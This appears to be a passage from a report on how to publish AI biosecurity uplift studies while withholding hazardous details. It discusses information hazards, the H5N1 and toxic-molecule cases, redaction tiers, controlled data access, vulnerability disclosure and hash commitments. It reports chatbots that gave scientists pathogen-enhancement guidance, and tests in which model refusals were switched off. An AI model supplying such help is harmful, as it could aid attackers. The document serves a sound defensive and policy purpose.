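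These recoded figures cover only the AI group, so they explain some of its failures but do not give a new estimate of uplift, which would require the same check of the control group's notebooks. In the control group, 14 people completed the cloning task. Suppose 34 people in that group had used a workable combination and method. Their success rate at the bench would have been 41%, the same as in the AI group, and slightly more people would have found a workable plan without AI than with it. If only 20 had done so, AI would have helped people plan, but those 20 would have done much better at the bench than the AI group, with a success rate of 70%. The AI group's figures are compatible with either possibility, so correcting only that group's data could bias the comparison. The reanalysis also leaves the trial's final results unchanged, because it changes only the explanation for people's failures.

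### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared advice from mid-2025 models with advice from models released in 2026. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that had mattered most and handle poorly written questions much better, and they suggest that a future trial could find more uplift. This seems plausible, particularly for the cloning task, where bad plans caused many people to fail. But the comparison covers only the quality of the advice, which someone would still have to follow in a laboratory.

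Newer models still make serious mistakes on harder cloning problems. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can design a complete cloning experiment, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full laboratory plan, and after ten attempts at each, it had still not solved 14 of 50. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already understood the experiment could see what was wrong. A novice would have the same trouble with them as the participants had with the answers Torres described. These results don't contradict the reanalysis, since choosing from a short list of DNA pieces is only a small part of designing a whole experiment.

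Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their 77 forecasters again after showing them the trial's results. The median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared and might give higher ones now. If 7% is right and the control group does about as well as before, a repeat of the same size would have almost no chance of detecting the difference.

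The forecasters had also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. The median was 0.7% when they imagined a later trial with a much larger effect, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

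## Which parts of an experiment can teach an attacker

Active Site could publish detailed results at fairly low risk because its participants had made nothing dangerous. Researchers who ask people to plan an attack, or who question a model about real pathogens, have to check whether their material contains instructions, or even hints about what is worth trying, that would help an attacker.

### Techniques and attention

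Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines information hazards as risks from true information, whether it has already spread or only might. A chatbot's wrong instructions therefore don't count, however alarming they look. Bostrom, a philosopher, set out to catalogue these risks and did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

A hazardous technique shows someone how to do something harmful. It may be exact data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that a skilled person can develop alone. Sometimes an attacker only needs to learn that something is possible.

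An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a promising idea, even one that is already known. An attacker has to find a good option among many, so anything that shortens the list helps. In the boiler example, a headline announcing that most faults are caused by one cheap part shows the landlord where to start and may persuade him to try, even though it doesn't teach him a technique the way a page on fitting a gas valve would.

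*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of information that encouraged a weapons programme without explaining how to make a weapon. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. It is hard to know whether either programme would have started anyway.

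Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. For example, if researchers describe nine of their ten tasks and withhold the tenth, readers can infer that the tenth worried them.

### What each part could reveal

A full threat model contains few techniques, but it shows which methods and targets specialists consider most plausible, which saves an attacker some planning. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends keeping full threat models out of public reports. A sentence or two about the assumed attacker's skills and resources is usually enough for readers to judge whether the participants were suitable.

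An experiment's task list shows which stages of an attack experts think are necessary and, by omission, which ones an attacker could skip. A list of harmless proxy tasks reveals much less, but a table matching each proxy to the dangerous procedure it represents could reveal nearly as much as a list of the dangerous procedures.

A scoring guide can serve almost as a manual, as in the boiler example. The points for each answer also show which steps matter most.

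Transcripts contain the model's answers and the questions that produced them. An expert's questions can be more useful than the answers, because a novice often doesn't know what to ask. If the expert challenges a mistake and the model corrects it, the transcript contains advice that an expert has checked. It also identifies a model that answered the questions.

Describing the elicitation method can teach people how to get better results from a model, possibly on many other subjects too. Experts disagree about how much of the method to publish. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many favour full disclosure, which would help readers interpret the scores. Testers could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation without explaining what they did.

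### Why a null result can be sensitive

When a study finds no uplift, its overall result is usually safe to publish, but its analysis of failures may not be, because that analysis can show which step stopped people.

Suppose a task has four steps, and people who reach each step pass it 90%, 90%, 90% and 5% of the time. The chance of finishing is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 3.6%

An attacker who doesn't know these rates might spend months perfecting the first step, but even a perfect first step would raise his chance of finishing to only 4.1%. If he knew that the fourth step was the obstacle, he could hire someone for it, buy equipment or choose a method that avoids it. Finding a way to pass that step half the time would raise his chance to 36%.

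Lewis and colleagues likewise argue, about research in general, that when a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to publish. That piece may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. Participants who failed often lacked such know-how.

Researchers also have good reason to be more open about null results. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want greater transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check safety claims that others will rely on. Researchers can provide this transparency without helping attackers if they publish the overall result but not the explanation for the failures. Sample sizes, success rates and confidence intervals let readers judge whether the study could have found an effect. Readers seldom need to know which mistake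 ruined most attempts, although a few outside experts should probably have that information.

A null result can also become more sensitive over time. If participants failed because the model gave poor advice on one step, readers of the published result learn what to ask the model's successor.

### What a reviewer asks

Someone who decides whether to release a piece of material needs to know:

- whether it is new to the people who might misuse it
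- whether it is specific enough to act on
- whether they have the skill and equipment to use it
- whether it removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped or delayed them
- how much it would help the people who defend against attacks

For a study of a dangerous biological task, plausible answers might be:

| Material | New? | Specific? | Removes an obstacle? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
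| Number of participants and time limits | Yes | Yes | No | All readers |
| Overall success rates | Yes | Yes | Rarely | All readers |
| Complete scoring guide | Partly | Yes | Probably | A few expert reviewers |
| Mistakes that stopped most people | Often | Often | Yes | Experts, and agencies that could reinforce the obstacle |

The first two rows show why novelty and precision don't make information dangerous by themselves.

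What an experiment can teach also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that researchers can share easily rediscovered facts if the only attackers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably know them already. But if there are many unskilled attackers, those facts may help some of them solve a problem they could not have solved alone. A study of novices therefore needs more caution about elementary advice than an expert reviewer might expect.

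When reviewers are unsure how dangerous something is, Lewis and colleagues usually favour caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to be worse than overestimating it. For the same reason, they consider information that clarifies the hazard very valuable. This is an argument for running uplift studies and publishing their main results.

Too much caution can also do harm. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. This limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received the bacteria and found that an existing antitoxin did work, so the danger was smaller than it had seemed. They would probably have discovered this sooner if they had not had to wait for access.

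### "It is already public"

People who want to publish sensitive material, and companies whose models have produced it, often reply that the information is already public. As a complete argument, this needs four premises:

1. Every fact in the material is already public.
2. Anyone who would misuse the facts could find them and tell which are correct.
3. The facts are no more useful when someone has selected, ordered and corrected them.
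4. Drawing attention to them makes nobody more likely to attempt an attack.

If all four are true, publication does no harm. Specialists can check the first, and it may be true even of material that looks alarming to an outsider. The second is plausible for a professional virologist but much less so for a beginner.

The third is the weakest. Suppose twenty public videos show how to repair a boiler, but only one suits a landlord's model, and he needs a weekend to try each repair. If he picks videos at random, he will need ten or eleven weekends on average to find the right one. A friend who names the right video saves him more than nine weekends on average without telling him anything that wasn't public. Correcting an error in a public source can save as much time, particularly if he would never have noticed the error.

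Uplift studies exist because public facts may be more useful in some forms than in others. Language models learn largely from published text, and the control group can usually search the internet, so a model that only repackaged public facts could produce uplift only if the repackaging itself helped. In Anthropic's small planning trial, the group using Claude scored higher, which is at least some evidence that selecting and assembling information helps.

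Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, challenged the fourth premise in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018). He deliberately left out citations for some public hazards, arguing that each citation seems nearly harmless but that together they make dangerous details easy for everyone to find. The drawback is that readers can't check uncited claims.

Repeating a well-known fact often adds little, and withholding it may hamper defenders more than attackers. But showing that a fact is already public answers only the reviewer's question about novelty, so someone still has to consider the other questions.

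### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute over publishing hazardous biology began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to stop publication.

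In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against full publication and wanted the journals to omit what others would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the security risk. The shortened papers would still have reported that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Health agencies needed that warning, but it was also an idea hazard, so the omissions could remove only part of the risk.

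The board reversed its position in March 2012 after the researchers revised and clarified their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records unanimous support for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. All 18 advisers had the same manuscript of Fouchier's paper and the same security briefing, but they disagreed about its risks and benefits. The majority thought that the information would not enable misuse in the near term and might improve surveillance of bird flu. The minority thought that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling", and that surveillance systems were not yet good enough to benefit much.

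Part of the disagreement was about what the experiment had shown. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that, after the vote, *Science* promised a clearer account. Ferrets that caught the modified virus through the air had not died of it, and early accounts that left this out may have made the work look more dangerous than it was.

The board also had a practical reason to change its mind. Ken Berns, one of its members, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the redacted details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Withholding the details from attackers therefore also meant withholding them from many defenders.

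By then the argument had publicised the research around the world. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can publicise research in this way and show attackers which methods experts fear most. The board recommended identifying such problems before anyone has done the work and written it up.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues reported that a model for designing medicines could also generate poisons. Urbina and Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. They had not considered misuse until the company was invited to speak about it at a conference organised by Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute. They redirected their model towards toxic molecules, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 that met their criteria. These included known chemical weapons and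 new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than the known ones.

Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* treats the result as evidence that someone can easily redirect such a model, not that the molecules are toxic. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, add that an attacker would find it easier to make an established chemical weapon, since the methods are known and partly published. Their view deserves consideration but is not fully independent, because several of them worked at Spiez Laboratory and one had co-written the original paper.

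The company had used public data and software similar to programs anyone could obtain, so the first premise of the "already public" argument was largely true. The paper added the idea of reversing the purpose of such a model and proof that this took little time. Both are useful mainly to an attacker who has the chemical skill to continue.

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins about the episode, gives an unusually frank account of the review. The researchers withheld details of their approach but let the journal's reviewers see them. Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more from it. Publication took five months, and the journal released the paper before telling the researchers.

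Ekins lists later invitations from governments and arms control bodies, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports a briefing for the White House science office. Defenders paid attention, but meetings alone don't show that anyone is safer. Ekins still asks whether the work should have happened at all. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can't answer that, because the authors already know the result and the only choice left is how much to tell others.

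### Transcripts in the New York Times

Scientists who had tested chatbots for biological risks also had to decide what to disclose. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) drew on more than a dozen conversations that they had shared. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had tested an unreleased model for an AI company and said it had described how to make a pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it. He asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name or other specifics, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company. Esvelt shared some of his conversations but withheld others that he considered too dangerous.

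The testers worried that publicity could guide attackers, but they also hoped it would make companies improve their safeguards. Relman said the company had added some safeguards after his tests, but not enough. The article left out exact instructions but described the general ideas behind several of the conversations. That description created some of the attention hazard that Esvelt warned about in 2018.

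Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged the content of Esvelt's conversations with an older Gemini model to be public and harmless, and Google said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. OpenAI said one of the ChatGPT examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm.

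Sanderford's distinction is important because a fluent answer can be wrong or useless. But the companies' shared reply sets too high a bar, since an answer that is insufficient for an attack can still save an attacker months. One scientist who received 8,000 words of instructions thought they contained errors but could still have helped significantly. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the transcripts for the newspaper, thought some could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

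The transcripts can't show how large that help would be, because there was no control arm and the testers chose which conversations to share, presumably the most worrying ones. Outsiders also can't check whether the answers were new or correct without the withheld specifics. The newspaper partly addressed this by showing the transcripts to seven experts, whose comments give readers some independent opinion without the full text. Measuring uplift would still require a comparison with answers from similar scientists who had only the internet.

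Skilled users are also a practical concern. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". That was the company's judgement, and it doesn't show how much the models helped the scientists.

### Why researchers test something else

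Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bars member states from the most direct test of whether AI helps novices make a biological weapon, which is to let them try. States may not develop, produce or acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because this wording depends on purpose, it allows defensive research on dangerous agents, and a team might argue that measuring uplift is protective. But the article separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, so participants could not legally complete a weapon.

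The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing or producing chemical weapons, or helping or encouraging anyone else to do so. Governments apply the convention to individuals through national law.

Other rules restrict the earlier stages. The American H5N1 work took place under a programme that regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins, with inspections and security reviews, and such laboratories are unsuitable for untrained volunteers. The US health department's 2013 rules allowed funding for certain H5N1 experiments only if no safer method could answer the same question. A proposal will often fail that test because a harmless substitute would work. Epstein notes that these funding policies, through the 2024 version, covered only government-funded research. They would not by themselves have stopped an AI company from paying for a risky trial, though other laws might have.

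Security law can also apply to publication. During the H5N1 dispute, the Dutch government considered blocking Fouchier's paper under export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Researchers on the same project may therefore face different limits on what they can share if they work in different countries.

Cyber researchers have more freedom because they can build a network of their own and let an agent really attack it. Biologists usually have to choose a proxy task, and then they lose certainty about the steps it leaves out. If p₁ and p₀ are the success rates on the proxy with and without AI, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances of completing the remaining steps afterwards, then

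real uplift = p₁q₁ − p₀q₀

Suppose the success rates from the coffee machine trial apply to the landlord, who also has to persuade a shop to sell him a gas valve:

| Chance of getting the valve | Success with AI | Success without AI | Real uplift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for everyone | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 1.75 |
| 10% for everyone | 7% | 4% | 3 points | 1.75 |
| 20% with AI, 10% without | 14% | 4% | 10 points | 3.5 |

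If AI makes no difference to the missing step, the ratio stays the same but the difference shrinks. If AI helps with that step, the proxy understates the ratio. Kuhn told the New York Times that making a virus isn't necessarily the main problem for experienced attackers, so even a perfect laboratory trial would leave out important steps.

The proxy may also misrepresent the steps it does include. A model may help with a harmless organism but refuse to discuss a dangerous one. Some developers may exclude virology from a model's training data, so the model could do well on the proxy and badly on the real task. Testers can switch off the refusals, but they can't assume that the model's knowledge of the proxy extends to the real task.

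The same doubt arose in 2012 about experiments on ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because flu spreads among them somewhat as it does among people, and testing the modified virus on humans would have been unethical. A minority of the board pointed out that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, in which case watching for the laboratory mutations could distract health agencies from more important ones.

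## How results are published with sensitive details withheld

Some material may be too sensitive to publish even when researchers choose a harmless proxy. They can still publish most of what a reader needs to judge the comparison and let a smaller group check the rest.

### Three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed sorting information from biological safety tests into three tiers. The proposal came out of discussions with experts, and the forum describes it as its member companies' preliminary thinking.

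| Tier | Who sees it | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Research question, general field, type of test, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques used to strengthen the model |
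| 3. Private | People who need the information to act on it, such as the developer or a security agency | Specific weaknesses that someone could exploit, training data, private test sets |

The first tier is fairly detailed. For a trial with human participants, it includes how well people did without AI and the study's statistical power. For a question benchmark, it includes one sample question, with a detail such as the name of the virus removed if necessary.

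The tier for a piece of information can change. The Frontier Model Forum marks 8 of its 18 categories as dependent on the result. Researchers would normally name the model they tested, for example, but if an unreleased model gives dangerous help and has weak safeguards, naming it would show attackers which model to target. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The forum also suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

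Deciding how much to publish after seeing the results is reasonable for sensitive explanations but dangerous for basic results. A company that publishes full figures for harmless models and only the word "high" for dangerous ones is reporting selectively, even if it acts from caution. Outsiders would then know the least about the most important decisions. A company can avoid this by promising, before it sees any results, to publish a fixed set of numbers whatever they turn out to be. The results would then affect only how much the company explains.

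### What a reader needs and what an attacker wants

Little of the information a reader needs to check a comparison would tell an attacker which method to use, in what order to do the steps, or where people go wrong. The reader needs to know how many people were in each group, what they had access to, how long they worked, every outcome the researchers measured, how uncertain the results are, and how consistently the graders scored them.

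Suppose a team asks 200 science graduates to plan a dangerous biological procedure on paper. Half of them have the internet and a named model with its safeguards switched off, and half have only the internet. Everyone works alone for 16 hours and hands in one plan. Two graders, who don't know which group a plan came from, mark three stages of each plan and settle their disagreements by discussion. The team could publish this table (all the numbers are invented):

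| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) | Plans on which graders first agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages passed (primary) | 18 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 9 (−0.4 to 18.4) | 93% |
| Stage P passed | 62 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 7 (−6.6 to 20.6) | 90% |
| Stage Q passed | 81 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 15 (2.9 to 27.1) | 88% |
| Stage R passed | 30 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 3 (−9.5 to 15.5) | 71% |

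A reader can see from this that the success rate doubled on the primary outcome, but the interval just includes zero, so the study neither establishes an uplift nor rules out a large one. The result for stage Q is strong taken alone, with a p-value of about 0.02, but it would miss the 0.0125 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for four outcomes.

The last column needs a small adjustment, because graders who fail nearly every plan will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

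kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, 13.5% of plans passed all three stages. If each grader passed that share at random, they would agree on 0.135² + 0.865² = 77% of plans. They actually agreed on 93%, so kappa for the primary outcome is (0.93 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.7. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for stage R. The graders evidently struggled to apply that part of the marking scheme, so the stage R result deserves little weight.

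The table does not describe any attack techniques. The team withheld the names of the stages, the marking scheme, the plans and the chat transcripts. It also shuffled the stages before giving them letters, because otherwise an attacker could tell from the low pass rate for stage R which step stops most people. The letters would protect very little if the team described the stages in order elsewhere in the report.

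Readers still can't tell whether the marking scheme rewards plans that would work, so somebody has to see the withheld material.

### Redaction and independent review

Redaction works best if the team writes the complete report first and then removes passages. If the team leaves out sensitive material from the start, readers may not be able to tell that anything is missing. For each gap, the team can state what kind of material it removed, how much, why, and who has read it. "Four pages of marking criteria, removed because they explain how to correct common errors" is much more useful than "removed for safety", because a reviewer can check whether the four pages do that.

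Because a conspicuous gap can attract attention, it is safer to remove a whole category, such as every marking scheme, than a single item.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, recommend giving the omitted details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the model report. A statement of this kind is only as good as the review behind it. A thorough review of an uplift study would go roughly like this:

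1. The company gives the reviewer the original analysis plan, the raw scores, the marking scheme, and a list of every group, run and outcome, including those it left out of the report.
2. The reviewer recalculates the published results and has specialists read a random sample of the plans and transcripts.
3. The reviewer writes a public statement on what it saw, what it couldn't see, and whether the omissions change the conclusion.
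4. The company may ask for the removal of a hazardous detail from the statement, but may not change the judgement.

The first step matters most, because a reviewer who receives only the finished report and the marking scheme can confirm that the scheme is sensible but will never notice an outcome that the team dropped. The review takes up already scarce expert time, but reading a sample of plans takes far less work than running the trial again.

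### Controlled access to data

A reviewer's statement lets readers rely on a check by one person or institute. Controlled access goes further by letting other qualified researchers repeat the analysis.

The best example is a study of the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen for dangerous sequences. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that the software did not reliably detect. They worked with the industry on software updates that greatly improved detection, and published the study in *Science* in October 2025. *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains that the project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential until the updates were in wide use.

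The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team decided to make its findings public and to control access to the data and code through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers who want the material give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive anything. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard, so access to one part does not give access to all of it.

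IBBIS can release material when the risk has fallen, another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes, and an endowment from the project's team pays for the programme. According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used the same IBBIS system for a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They published the overall performance of four screening tools but made the supplementary data available only by request to IBBIS.

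This is clearly better than telling other scientists that the data are too dangerous to share, and it provides the kind of channel that was missing for the H5N1 papers. But IBBIS is not entirely independent of the researchers whose data it controls. The team endowed the programme, and the follow-up paper lists IBBIS among its affiliations. A sceptic without a university post might also find it hard to prove a legitimate purpose. IBBIS could ease both concerns by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses, and why it refuses them.

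An uplift team could store its marking schemes and plans in the same way. Similarly, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access to the AI tools themselves, partly because it provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool after they get it.

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Cyber researchers have an advantage over biologists because someone can usually fix the weaknesses they find. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the software's maintainers about a flaw, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. Maintainers would have less reason to fix a flaw if they could keep it secret forever. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* gives 90 days as the usual deadline. OpenAI's policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, dates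 from June 2025.

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. The researchers therefore described most of the flaws only in general terms, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

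Carlini and colleagues could still publish a useful comparison between models without revealing any attack technique. In an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to a footnote, the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. The comparison doesn't give the exact number of attempts for either model, so readers can't calculate the success rates from it.

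Outsiders could also check some of the results. Contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the security company Aisle replicated many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. Aisle could test how unusual Mythos Preview's abilities were only because Anthropic had released details of those examples.

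Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) gives these totals for all its Claude models on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The rate may differ for the other 31,590, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings and the reviewed ones may not be typical. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the same outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms.

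Only 12% of the reported flaws have a patch, which makes it hard to choose a deadline for publishing. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the old 90-day limit for flaws the company reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch appears if that is sooner. It may allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before giving full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. A shorter deadline warns defenders earlier and puts more pressure on maintainers, but it could also expose more unpatched software if volunteers can't keep up.

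Biologists can seldom follow this 90-day timetable. The screening software in the Wittmann study could be updated, but no one can immunize the public against a newly described pathogen that quickly. For most biological details, researchers would need to set a date to review whether to keep them secret, without promising to release them.

### Proving that a withheld document existed

Readers may reasonably suspect that a company will tidy up a secret document before showing it to anyone. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. It works as follows:

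1. The company finishes the document and calculates its hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the document secret.
3. When it later releases the document, anyone can calculate the hash again and compare.

If someone has changed even one comma, the hashes will not match. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash or find a second document with the same hash. Carlini and colleagues published 15 of these hashes, using the standard SHA-3 function, for flaws and attacks they couldn't yet describe. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

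A hash alone may not hide the contents of a very short document. Suppose the coffee machine team commits to a file that contains only the number of successes in each of two groups of thirty. Each number can be anything from 0 to 30, so there are only 31 × 31 = 961 possible files. An outsider who knows the format can quickly hash them all and see which one matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

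A hash commitment shows that a particular file existed by the time the hash was published, but not that the file's contents are true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the hashed files could even be empty. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check the hashes in its public ledger of findings, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. The commitment dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the date a hash first appeared there, so an outsider who wants proof of timing needs an independent copy of the page.

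Another weakness is that a company could commit to ten versions of an analysis and open only the most flattering one. Readers can detect this if every hash stays visible, and Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. In November it lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates, which it marked in the ledger.

A public ledger also lets outsiders check whether a company keeps to its timetable. About three weeks after the dashboard opened, VulnCheck, which sells security services, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed. The count comes from a vendor and describes an early stage of the programme, but no one could have made it without the ledger.

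For an uplift study, researchers could publish a hash of the raw scores, the marking scheme and the full list of outcomes. The reviewer would confirm that the hash matches the files it examined. If the company released the files years later, readers could use the hash to check that they were the same ones.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its more extensive requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

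SB 53 allows a developer to remove material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

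New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to repeat them. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that version with wording modelled on California's law, including similar duties to publish and grounds for redaction.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the AI Office, the EU regulator, a detailed report on each of its most capable models, and may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show the regulator only reassuring examples. The company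 publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards from the summary.

The European regulator sees much more than the public does, while Californians get a summary with marked redactions that no outside reviewer has to check. None of these rules specifically requires a human uplift study or lists the figures such a study must report. A Californian developer could probably comply by summarising a trial in one paragraph, without giving the size of the control group. All three jurisdictions also allow redactions to protect trade secrets, so a lawful redaction may have nothing to do with preventing attacks.

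### Who judges the omissions

Critics of tiered disclosure object that it leaves the important judgements to insiders. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies helped write the tiers, decide what goes into each, and largely choose whom to trust. If everyone in the network depends on the same companies for access, money or future work, a weak study may never be read by anyone determined to find its flaws.

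Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Schneier on Security objected that one company was deciding which infrastructure to defend first, and that people with no say would be harmed by its mistakes. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing, because the programme excluded most of them. Anthropic later loosened the partners' confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that partners had originally asked for those agreements.

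Defenders of the tiers can reply that an independent reviewer can read everything and then say publicly whether the omissions affect the conclusion, without revealing the details. For example, the reviewer could write, "The withheld outcomes show a larger effect than the published one." This would alert readers without helping an attacker.

This is a good reply if the reviewer is free to say such a thing. A company that hires three reviewers and prints only the friendliest statement is still reporting selectively. A company should name the reviewer before it knows the results, agree the fee in advance, and give up any right to block an unfavourable verdict. Ideally, a government institute or a critic of the company would choose at least one reviewer.

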